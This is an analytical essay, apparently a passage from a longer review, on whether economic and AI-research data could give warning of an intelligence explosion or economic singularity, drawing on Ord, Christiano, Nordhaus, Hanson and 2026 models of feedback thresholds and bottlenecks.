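Whether his prediction holds on a hyperbola depends on the feedback strength, r. With r = 2, each doubling takes half the time remaining before the infinity. A four-year doubling therefore starts eight years before the infinity and ends four years before it. The one-year doubling starts two years before it, which leaves a two-year gap between the doublings. With r = 3, each doubling takes three quarters of the remaining time, and the one-year doubling starts just as the four-year doubling ends. If r is any higher, the two doublings overlap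 and the prediction fails.

Read literally, Christiano's criterion also ensures less warning than it seems to. In yearly data, output doubles in four years if it grows at an ordinary 3 per cent for three years and then by 83 per cent in the fourth. Christiano expected smoother growth than this, but a critic who relies on his criterion should say how smooth the growth has to be.

The main objection is that world output may be the wrong series to watch. AI systems could take over most of the research inside a few companies while builders, hospitals and regulators carry on at their usual speed. AI capability would then explode before output had doubled in four years, and perhaps before it had moved at all. Christiano answers that somewhat weaker systems will come before very powerful ones, and that people will have strong reasons to use them. The disagreement is about how much the weaker systems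 could earn and how long firms would take to use them. If research can speed up much sooner than firms can reorganise, normal output growth is poor evidence against an intelligence explosion, though it is still good evidence that a gradual economic explosion is not already far advanced.

### Feedback that takes time

In a hyperbolic model, feedback is continuous. In practice, a better AI system speeds up progress only after it has helped to produce its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. For capability to become infinite by a finite date, the generation time has to keep shrinking, as in Solomonoff's example. Ord proves that it must shrink fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period, and that the gains from those cycles must add up without limit.

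A slight difference in how quickly the rounds shorten can determine whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit. Infinitely many rounds then never fit into a finite period, so capability stays finite even if each round multiplies it by an enormous factor. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many rounds do fit, and adding only 1/n to capability in the nth round is enough to make it infinite. Ord concludes that growth towards an infinity depends much more on shortening the rounds than on getting more from each one.

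To see how this relates to the hyperbola, suppose the first round takes a year, each round raises capability by 10 per cent, and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

| Years since the start | Length of a round | Growth at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 10% a year |
| 5 | 6 months | 21% a year |
| 7.5 | 3 months | 46% a year |
| 9 | 1.2 months | 159% a year |
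| 9.2 | 1 month | 214% a year |

This is almost exactly the hyperbola with r = 2 and an infinity after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, growth stops speeding up after a little over nine years and continues at 214 per cent a year, which is a singularity in the looser sense. If the minimum is six months, growth stops speeding up after five years and continues at 21 per cent a year. The capability data are identical in all three cases until a limit is reached, so a forecaster who wants to know how far the acceleration can go has to study the rounds themselves. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

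In Ord's examples, a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, better methods for the main training run take months, and better software around an existing model may take seconds. He expects the fastest of these loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

However, a minimum generation time doesn't guarantee a slow run-up unless something also limits the gain from each round. If rounds take six months and bring successive gains of 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent, growth rises from about 16 per cent in the first year to 68 per cent in the second.

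It might be possible to measure the feedback directly instead of waiting for growth to speed up. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. In the standard equation this elasticity is r, and a value above 1 implies that capability becomes infinite in finite time. Ord shows that this inference depends on the equation. If capability is A and it improves at a speed of A × log(A), the elasticity is above 1 at every level (it is about 1.2 when A is 100), yet A never becomes infinite in finite time. It grows doubly exponentially, which means its logarithm grows exponentially. An elasticity above 1 would still matter a great deal for this question, because doubly exponential growth also becomes many times faster than any growth before it.

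A series can even reach infinity without a singularity. Ord's example is the average time a machine works before making a mistake. If its reliability rises to 100 per cent, that time becomes infinite, although the machine may be no better at anything outside the test. He thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, behaves somewhat like this. A rapidly steepening time horizon would therefore be weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than it looks.

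### How long ordinary variation can hide a rise

Growth varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose yearly growth varies around its long-run average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and then the average rises permanently. How many years of data would we need to detect the rise?

The average of n years has a standard deviation of 2/√n. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level reports a rise when that average is more than 1.645 of these standard deviations above the old one. For the test to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the true rise has to be another 0.84 of them higher, about 2.49 in all. Solving for n gives

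years needed = (2.49 × 2 / rise)²

Halving the size of a rise in growth roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. A rise of 1 percentage point takes about 25 years to detect, a rise of 2 points takes about 7, and a rise of 5 points takes about 1.

After 25 years, the test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so by Bayes' theorem, finding nothing divides the odds of a 1-point rise in the growth rate by almost five. After only five years, the sensitivity is about 0.3, so finding nothing is weak evidence against such a rise and falls far short of ruling it out.

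These waiting times depend on favourable assumptions. The calculation supposes that:

- the old average and the usual variation are known exactly;
- each year's deviation is independent of the last and follows a bell curve;
- the rise happens all at once, on a known date, and lasts;
- somebody runs the test once, at the end.

If an analyst has to estimate the old average growth rate from 50 earlier years, detecting a 1-point rise takes about 50 years instead of 25. With only 25 earlier years, the estimate is so uncertain that practically no amount of later data would be enough. Booms and slumps also tend to last, which lengthens the wait. If the correlation between one year's deviation from the average and the next year's is 0.3, detecting a 1-point rise takes about 46 years instead of 25.

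Running the test every year, or choosing the starting date after looking at the chart, makes false alarms more common. A critic could argue that the apparent acceleration in 2024 in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, may be one of these false alarms.

Statistical offices also publish early estimates of output from partial data and correct them later, sometimes years later. If an early figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 1-point rise takes about 31 years. Revisions can also move the figures for a whole run of years in the same direction, so an acceleration may already have happened without appearing in the published series. Sources differ even on population, which is much easier to count. World population growth in 1963 was 2.1 per cent in FRED and 2.3 per cent on one Our World in Data page.

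Population growth varies much less from year to year than output growth. From 1963 to 1970, every figure in FRED's table lies between 2.04 and 2.12 per cent, partly because demographers fill in the years between censuses with smooth estimates. Even if we assume a generous standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, a gap of half a point is detectable in a single year. This is a large part of why the absence argument worked against von Foerster's curve. The same argument is harder to make about output, because output growth is roughly twenty times as noisy.

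A hyperbola rises slowly at first, so the formula for a sudden rise doesn't apply to it directly. An economy with a known average growth rate of 3 per cent might begin hyperbolic growth from that rate, with the same 2 points of yearly variation. The most sensitive test for the acceleration gives more weight to later years, when the hyperbola predicts a larger rise. If r is 2, this test reaches an 80 per cent chance of detecting the acceleration about 18 years before the hyperbola becomes infinite, when growth is about 5.6 per cent and has been accelerating for more than 15 years. If r is 3, the test reaches the same chance less than 8 years before that date, when growth is about 6.6 per cent.

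On a smooth path of this kind, there would be a warning, but it would come late. A decade of ordinary growth is strong evidence against growth becoming infinite within the next five years if r is 2 or 3, but it is very little evidence about whether that will happen in thirty years.

### S-curves and tests for explosive series

A slowdown is just as hard to see. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the distance to the ceiling already covered. If growth starts at 5 per cent a year, it is still 4.5 per cent when the curve has covered a tenth of the distance. With 2 percentage points of yearly variation, even the best test would not have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the slowdown until the curve was about 28 per cent of the way up, well past the point where Modis places the knee. An analyst who sees a steady exponential in noisy data can't tell whether it will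 continue, bend upwards or flatten. A sceptic who sees no acceleration therefore has no better grounds for predicting a plateau than for predicting a speed-up.

Economists have developed tests for series that grow too fast for ordinary explanations, mainly to find bubbles in asset prices. The best-known method, by Phillips, Shi and Yu, compares each change in a series with the level just before it. In a random walk the two are unrelated, but in an explosive series a higher level tends to be followed by a larger rise. The test is called right-tailed because only a clearly positive relation counts as evidence of explosive growth. To catch an episode that began recently, the method repeats the test over many stretches of the data with different starting points, then compares the largest result with a threshold that allows for the repeated testing.

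Applying this test to economic growth requires taking the logarithm of output first. Otherwise, plain exponential growth would count as explosive, because a constant percentage of a higher level is a larger amount. In logarithms, exponential growth is a steady drift, and an explosive result means that the growth rate rises with the logarithm of output, as in Ord's equation with A × log(A). The test therefore checks for super-exponential growth, but a positive result doesn't show whether output would become infinite in finite time.

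The tests also date the start of an explosive episode later than it began. The series has to be explosive for some time before the statistic crosses its threshold, and researchers often ignore crossings that last only a few observations. The delay depends on the number of observations, so it is much shorter in calendar time for monthly share prices than for yearly output. Splitting a year's growth into monthly figures shortens the delay only to the extent that each month adds new information.

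## Growth that starts only past a threshold

The calculations for a gradual approach treated feedback strength as a constant. An economy with r = 2 was heading for an infinity from the start, and someone with enough data could have noticed. But feedback strength can change as technology improves. Machines add nothing to the pace of research until they can do research themselves, and then they may add a great deal. If feedback is weak now and becomes strong in three years, current growth reflects only the weak feedback.

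Two hypothetical worlds have the same AI industry. In both, the feedback strength is 0.6, companies add researchers and chips at the same rate, and AI technology improves by the same percentage every year. In the first world, AI systems will master the last few research tasks in three years, and the feedback strength will jump to 1.5. In the second, AI systems will never master those tasks. For the next three years, every growth series will be the same in both worlds. A test for acceleration would therefore have a sensitivity equal to its false-alarm rate, so the absence of acceleration is no evidence about which world we live in.

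This is a serious objection to the absence argument, but it assumes that nothing changes on the way to the threshold. Whether that is realistic depends on what the feedback consists of and how quickly it can strengthen.

### Feedback below, at and above one

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines growth when technology improves but human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. If the feedback strength is below one, a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology raises the speed of improvement by less than 1 per cent, so the growth rate drops.

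| Feedback strength | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate after technology has doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 7.1% | Growth fizzles out |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 10% | 14.1% | Self-sustaining acceleration |

In the middle case, the feedback is exactly one, and any small change in it makes growth speed up or slow down. Technology keeps improving even when the feedback is below one. Ord notes that diminishing returns of this standard kind can't stop the improvement on their own.

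Even when feedback is well below the threshold of one, steady exponential growth can continue for decades, because outside inputs are not fixed in practice. Moore's Law is an example. The philosopher Thorstad writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept chips improving on schedule only by using vastly more labour and capital.

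In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, the technology is the efficiency of AI algorithms, and the feedback strength is the sum of the strengths of two loops. In the first, each improvement directly makes the next one easier or harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this loop's strength is well below one, because researchers find the easy improvements first. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. The strength of this second loop is the product of the strengths of its two steps.

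Suppose the direct loop contributes 0.3. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises AI capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the speed of improvement by 0.3 per cent. The total is 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, just below the threshold. If AI becomes a slightly better researcher, so that the last figure is 0.4, the total is 1.1. (These numbers are invented. The paper's own rough calibration puts current feedback below the threshold but rising.)

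The threshold is separate from full automation, although people often confuse the two. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that it might not, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. The feedback can also pass the threshold of one while humans still do some of the research.

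Crossing the threshold may not show up in economic output either. The paper separates the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones the wider economy needs. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI development for the acceleration to start. AI could improve faster and faster at optimising software, and at other work where a computer can check the answer, while its usefulness in messier jobs grows much as before.

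### Feedback between sectors

A sector with weak feedback of its own can still be part of an explosion if it and other sectors speed each other up. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the condition for this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They add up technological feedback, in which discoveries in one sector make research in another more productive, and economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns.

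In an invented example, a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips raises the speed of its own improvement by 0.6 per cent and the speed of the other's by 0.5 per cent. Each sector on its own is far below the threshold. But if both improve by 1 per cent, each then improves 1.1 per cent faster, so the pair is above it. The general condition, which also covers more sectors and unequal links, is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of these elasticities exceeds one. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the network amplifies an improvement in its most self-reinforcing combination of sectors.

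Evidence of weak feedback in software alone therefore does not show that AI progress as a whole is below the threshold. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation uses recent trends in AI progress, but it starts from full automation of software research, the step a sceptic is most likely to doubt.

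The loops also work at different speeds. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips. Chip production, which depends on building factories, is therefore the loop most likely to pass the threshold. Its effects would also be the easiest for outsiders to see, since nobody can build chip factories on that scale unnoticed.

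### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck can make progress look flat for a long time even without a change in feedback. If a share f of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this point about automation, and Thorstad uses it against the singularity. If nine tenths of the steps in an algorithm take no time, it still runs only ten times as fast. Charles Jones describes the slow steps as weak links, which limit what the strong ones can achieve.

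Suppose AI takes over another 10 per cent of research work every year, starting from nothing. Research is twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. After ten, human work no longer limits its speed. Most of the speed-up comes at the end, so it looks like a threshold to anyone who watches only the speed of research, even though the share of tasks that AI can do has risen steadily throughout.

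Whether growth starts only past a threshold depends on how automation advances. If AI halves the remaining human work every year, research speed doubles every year, with no late jump.

The formula also assumes that no amount of one task can make up for too little of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows some substitution. In its model, human researchers move to the tasks that AI can't do, and the share of those tasks limits total research effort even if AI labour is unlimited. The last column uses the degree of substitution from the paper's calibration.

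| Share of tasks that AI can do | Ceiling with no substitution | Ceiling with some substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

Research would approach these limits only with a practically endless supply of AI labour, so the last column is not a forecast. It does show that the familiar figure of ten times at 90 per cent depends heavily on assuming that tasks can't substitute for each other at all.

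Computing power for experiments may be a harder limit. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) analyzes this limit, assuming that AI can already replace human researchers and that the stock of chips is fixed. If extra thinking can substitute well for extra experiments, the feedback from having more AI researchers counts in full. If it can't, the shortage of chips eventually cancels that feedback, and an explosion requires the direct loop to exceed one by itself. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

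They tried to find out which case is real by estimating the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. An elasticity of one separates the two cases. Their first method gave 2.58, which means that researchers and chips are good substitutes. The second, which allowed for experiments getting more expensive as models grow, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution. The data are also rough. Lacking better figures, they assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. So we can't tell from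 this evidence whether a bottleneck would stop the feedback.

Bottlenecks can cause false alarms too. AI might quickly improve one part of the training process and leave another unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together. If both need the same amount of compute at first and AI cuts one requirement to a hundredth, the total falls by only about half. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. They call this a growth spurt, and consider such spurts likely because AI will almost certainly help with some parts of training more than others. A short acceleration in AI progress would therefore be weaker evidence for a coming singularity than it might seem.

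### The first nuclear reactor

In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Every chain of fissions dies out if k is below one, but the chains grow if it is above one. The finished pile had a k of about 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled roughly every two minutes, whereas a k of 0.9994 would not have sustained a reaction.

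Yudkowsky expected a similar divide in AI. A system that improves itself should either stall or take off, because gradual improvement would require diminishing returns of just the right strength. On this view, a long period without a take-off is weak evidence about how close one is.

However, the pile did give warning. Uranium releases a few neutrons without any outside trigger. Each of them produces k neutrons on average in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. If k is below one, the total is

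1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

The pile multiplies stray neutrons by 2 at k = 0.5, by 10 at k = 0.9, and by 100 at k = 0.99. The bottleneck formula gives the same numbers, though for a different reason. As the pile grew, Fermi's team measured the neutrons and divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the neutron count. This figure would fall to zero at the critical size, so by extending its trend they could predict which layer would make the pile critical before they laid it. It was the 57th. They finished that layer on 1 December, and the reactor started the next day.

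The prediction was possible because each layer raised k only a little. In a gun-type atomic bomb, an explosive charge drives two pieces of uranium together, and k goes from well below one to well above it in about a thousandth of a second. A neutron counter next to the bomb the day before would have shown nothing unusual. Both devices have the same threshold at k = 1, and whether there is a warning depends on how gradually k reaches it.

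### How much warning there would be

The same reasoning works for technological growth. The calculation below is our own, and starts from the growth equation in Cunningham and colleagues. Let g be the growth rate of technology and F the feedback strength. Outside inputs, such as researchers and chips, grow steadily, and without any feedback they would keep technology growing at a rate of a. The growth rate then changes according to

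(dg/dt)/g = a − (1 − F)g

The growing inputs push growth up, and diminishing returns pull it down. If F is below one, growth settles where the two are equal:

g = a/(1 − F)

This is the reactor formula, with outside inputs in place of the stray neutrons and the growth rate in place of the neutron count. If outside inputs contribute 1 per cent a year, technology grows at 2 per cent a year when the feedback strength is 0.5, 10 per cent at 0.9, and 100 per cent at 0.99. Growth should therefore be well above normal before the feedback strength reaches 1.

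But growth takes roughly 1/a years to settle at its new rate in this equation, or a century if outside inputs contribute 1 per cent a year. If the feedback strengthens faster than that, it can pass the threshold before growth has settled.

Suppose growth has settled and the feedback strength then rises in a straight line, reaching one after T years. At that moment, growth is aT/(1 − e^(−aT)) times its starting rate, whatever the feedback strength was at the start. The table compares the economy with AI research. The economy grows at 2 per cent a year, half of it from feedback, so a is 1 per cent. In AI research, outside inputs roughly triple every year, in line with the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use for staff and chips. If the speed of improvement rises in proportion to those inputs, growth takes only about 11 months to settle.

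| Time the feedback takes to reach the threshold | Growth of the economy by then | Growth of AI technology by then |
|---|---|---|
| None (a sudden jump) | 2.0% a year | unchanged |
| 6 months | 2.0% a year | 1.3 times its starting rate |
| 2 years | 2.0% a year | 2.5 times |
| 10 years | 2.1% a year | 11 times |

An approach to a threshold shows up in the data beforehand if it is slow, but not if it is a sudden jump. How slow it must be depends on the series. For the economy, even a ten-year approach is practically a jump, since nobody could detect a rise in growth from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent in normal data. In AI research, two years is enough for the rate of progress to more than double. So if AI progress has not sped up at all, that is real evidence against a threshold that research has been approaching for several years, while ordinary output growth is hardly any evidence against it.

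In the equation, growth speeds up gradually from its old rate once the threshold is crossed, much as the output of Fermi's reactor took minutes to double. If the feedback strength jumps from 0.5 to 1.5, AI technology in this example reaches infinity in about eight months, but the economy takes 69 years. For the economy to get there within ten years, the feedback strength would have to jump to almost 6. Someone who expects an economic singularity within a decade therefore can't rely on a threshold alone, and must also assume a sudden addition to the inputs, such as millions of AI workers, which would raise growth directly.

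The calculation is simplified. Feedback is unlikely to rise in a straight line, and growth takes longer to settle if parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. With half the push from outside inputs, the two-year approach would raise AI growth by about 65 per cent instead of 150.

### Earlier jumps in growth

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) that history is a sequence of growth modes, each roughly exponential and far faster than the last. Hunting societies doubled in size about every 250,000 years. After the invention of farming, the world economy doubled about every 900 years, and since the Industrial Revolution it has doubled about every 15 years. Growth became almost 280 times faster in the first change and 60 times faster in the second. Another change on that scale would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

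If Hanson is right, the acceleration would have been very hard to foresee from total output. A farming economy that doubles in 900 years grows by about 4 per cent in half a century, and one bad harvest could wipe that out. An economist in 1700 with perfect records would have found no sign in them that growth was about to become 60 times faster.

There were other signs, though they look like precursors now because we know what followed. People by the Sea of Galilee gathered and ground wild cereals about 23,000 years ago, more than ten thousand years before farming took hold. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of British mines from 1712. At the time, an observer would have had no obvious reason to pick the steam engine over the printing press or the mechanical clock, neither of which had changed the growth rate nearly as much as steam later would. A list of promising inventions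 would have included many false alarms.

Two changes in growth mode are too few to establish a pattern, and the early figures are rough guesses. In Yakovenko's population data, growth becomes super-exponential gradually, with no clean switch between modes. Hanson's history makes a sudden change more believable than it would be if growth had always been steady, but gives no reason to expect one in the next ten years rather than the next thousand.

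### Whether there is evidence for a threshold

A hidden threshold could explain any period without explosive growth, however long, so it is an easy excuse. Thorstad makes a related complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested in *Superintelligence* that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that AI might reach a level of general reasoning at which it could start to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad accepts that both are possible but says that Bostrom gives no evidence for either, so they add little support to his claim. Thorstad also accepts that some abilities appear suddenly as AI models get larger, but says that inferring a singularity from these jumps takes a further argument.

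Anyone who uses a threshold to explain why growth has not accelerated also needs independent evidence for the threshold, because the lack of acceleration so far is almost no evidence that a singularity will approach suddenly. In Thorstad's terms, a singularity is an extraordinary claim, so it starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence to raise it.

Models of AI research now offer some evidence that does not depend on whether explosive growth has already appeared. Tadepalli argues that an explosion with fixed chips and staff requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and the amount of research it can do per unit of computing power to grow fast enough. Exceeding one requirement can't make up for missing the other. He expresses each as a return that must be greater than 1, and estimates 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. Both estimates are very uncertain.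 When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the simulations ended in an explosion.

The estimates come from measured trends, which answers part of Thorstad's complaint. But the 49 per cent is not the probability of a singularity, because the model assumes that recent rates of return continue indefinitely and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, on which Whitfill and Wu's two methods gave different results. The result depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth exploded, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

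## Tests on national economic statistics

Output growth might hardly change as the economy approaches a threshold for explosive growth, so watching output alone may reveal very little. The best-known attempt to use national statistics, Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), therefore uses several other series as well. Nordhaus worked out what the US accounts should look like if information technology were pushing the economy towards explosive growth, and then checked them. He defined the singularity as starting when growth passes 20 per cent a year, and concluded that it "is not near".

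### How information could replace labour

The price of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. Nordhaus points out that this implies nothing about growth in the whole economy, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily firms can replace these with information capital, such as computers and software.

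The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 1.25, a 1 per cent fall in the price of information capital makes firms use 1.25 per cent more of it per worker, so its share of their spending grows as it gets cheaper. If the elasticity is below one, that share shrinks, and progress in computing eventually stops mattering because labour has become the bottleneck.

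The share matters because of how the growth of output adds up:

growth of output = capital's share × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of labour

Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. When the elasticity is above one, fast-improving capital takes a growing share of income, so its growth adds more to output growth, and the extra output pays for more capital.

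Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeds 200 per cent a year, the top of his chart. Wages also rise very fast, although labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Because capital improves at a constant rate and AI doesn't speed up research, growth in this model is super-exponential but not hyperbolic.

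The 2017 draft presents the simulation as a chart and doesn't list its starting values. The table below uses the same equations and assumes that capital starts with 30 per cent of income, that the capital stock grows by 4 per cent a year at first, and that net saving is a constant share of output.

| Year | Capital's share of income | Output growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4% |
| 10 | 36% | 5% |
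| 20 | 43% | 6% |
| 40 | 59% | 10% |
| 51 | 68% | 14% |
| 61 | 77% | 20% |

Growth then climbs more slowly than on Nordhaus's chart, but it passes 20 per cent when capital's share is close to his figure of 80 per cent. In the first decade, growth rises by only one percentage point, which would take decades to detect in ordinary data, while capital's share rises by six points. The US share stayed between about 30 and 42 per cent from 1948 to 2015, so a six-point rise would be hard to miss.

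### The six tests

The 2017 draft applies six tests to US data, most of which end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Estimates from 0.48 to 1.27 | Ambiguous |
| 2. Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| 3. Rising capital share of income | Up about 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive, about 100 years to go |
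| 4. Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Down 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Negative |
| 5. Rising share of information capital in all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property up from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Weakly positive, more than 100 years to go |
| 6. Productivity growth that the statistics miss | No general speed-up outside information technology | Negative |

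The first test concerns a central part of the model, but the evidence is inconclusive because published estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of one. Nordhaus's own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if technical progress has favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if it has steadily favoured one of them. He writes that the data "speak softly if at all". His separate estimates for information capital are mostly above one over the whole period since 1929, but the estimate for computers after 2000 is only 0.60.

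Even a precise estimate of the elasticity would describe only how well past machines replaced workers. Nordhaus uses airline pilots to show why future machines could differ. Going from two pilots in a cockpit to one doubles labour productivity, but going from one to none makes it infinite. If AI takes over whole jobs that earlier software only helped with, the elasticity could rise quickly, and no one could foresee this from a century of data.

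The century-long waits come from extending the trends in the two positive tests. If the capital share keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus calls this a primitive exercise and says nobody understands well why the share is rising. Housing and measurement problems may explain part of the rise. The fifth test was also less clearly positive than its label, because information-processing equipment fell from 4.5 per cent of all capital in 1990 to 3.7 per cent in 2012.

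The sixth test addresses a claim by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss a productivity boom from Silicon Valley. If statisticians underestimated how fast computers improve, airlines that use them would seem to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured productivity would grow faster. Nordhaus looked for this pattern across industries and didn't find it. Only computers and electronics stood out, and even there productivity growth slowed from 11.0 per cent a year in 1987–2000 to 4.5 per cent in 2000–14.

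This method can't catch errors in what consumers buy directly. Nordhaus estimates that their purchases of information technology are about 2.5 per cent of GDP. He writes that if statisticians missed 10 points of yearly productivity growth there, the total would be only 0.025 points too low, but the correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5 per cent of 10). An error of that size would matter when measured productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, but it's far too small to hide explosive growth.

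Nordhaus also considered whether growth could speed up because consumers shift their spending towards goods that are rapidly getting cheaper. Spending had shifted slightly away from these goods, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. In his model, a shift towards them could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-growing sector, so it could not produce a singularity.

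Nordhaus's first draft, from 2015, seems to have included tests for falling capital prices and accelerating wages in place of the first and sixth tests. The wage test also failed, since wage growth in private business slowed from 2.6 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.5 per cent in 2000–13. Nordhaus (2021) published the final article under the same title in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. Its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, is a little more cautious than the 2017 draft. In it, he calls the conclusion "tentative" and adds that the tests can give early warning.

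### How much the results rule out

If Nordhaus's model is right, the tests are strong evidence against a singularity within ten years. Ten years before growth passes 20 per cent a year, the model economy is already growing by 14 per cent a year, and 68 per cent of income goes to capital. Nothing like that was happening in the United States in 2015. But 61 years before growth reaches 20 per cent, the same economy would look fairly normal, so flat productivity growth is weak evidence against a singularity late this century.

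In this model, the capital share starts to rise early, so it is a sensitive test for a singularity. But it can also rise for many other reasons, such as growing corporate market power, so a positive result is weak evidence. The productivity growth test has low sensitivity until quite late. Counting four failures against two passes wrongly treats all six tests as equally informative.

The straight-line forecasts also give longer times than the model does. In the table, capital's share rises about 0.6 points a year in the first decade. At that pace it would take about 80 years to go from 30 to 80 per cent, but the rise speeds up, so it takes about 63. The elasticity matters even more. If it is 2 instead of 1.25, growth passes 20 per cent after about 33 years. A century is therefore a fair extrapolation of two slow trends as they stood around 2015, but a singularity could take less time.

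Robin Hanson, the economist who divides history into growth modes, commented on the paper's first draft in *Failed Singularity Model*. He stressed that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign, and he believed that the best estimates also put the elasticity of substitution below one. He thought the paper set a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a concrete, simple economic model of a singularity that fitted the data better, but he didn't claim that the results refuted every possible singularity.

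The 2026 models of AI research partly meet his challenge, because they are concrete and draw on measured trends. But the view that no singularity is coming fits today's national statistics at least as well.

A commenter in a forum thread named after Nordhaus's paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, thinks that he missed the point. The commenter argues that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly once it crosses a threshold, the effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data". The criticism is right about Nordhaus's model, which has no such feedback. A failed test of whether capital is gradually replacing labour gives little evidence about whether AI will soon speed up its own development.

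However, "by definition" is too strong. A threshold gives warning if the feedback strengthens slowly enough, though the warning would probably appear in AI research first. Better algorithms alone don't build houses or treat patients. For the economy to grow by 20 per cent a year, firms would need enormous numbers of chips, power stations and robots. Spending on them would show up in investment and the capital stock, possibly before output took off. How much warning this gives depends on how quickly firms can build, so the fifth test might be useful even if the second is not.

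Participants in another discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, considered how much Nordhaus's paper should change a forecast. One accepted slow productivity growth and slow capital trends as evidence against an early date. Based on these economic arguments alone, they would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 per cent, but still give a "meaningful probability" to one soon. They also objected that Nordhaus uses a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. The main alternative discussed was a projection by David Roodman, which extends a long historical trend in a single quantity with much less explanation of its causes. The same participant thought that recent decades of slow growth should delay the date given by such a projection by at least 20 to 40 years.

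### The Stanford tracker

Nordhaus hoped his tests would provide a running scoreboard. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now provides one with twelve US indicators, updated monthly. The lab kept his tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. It dropped his tests of the elasticity and hidden productivity growth because nobody publishes regular, reliable estimates of either.

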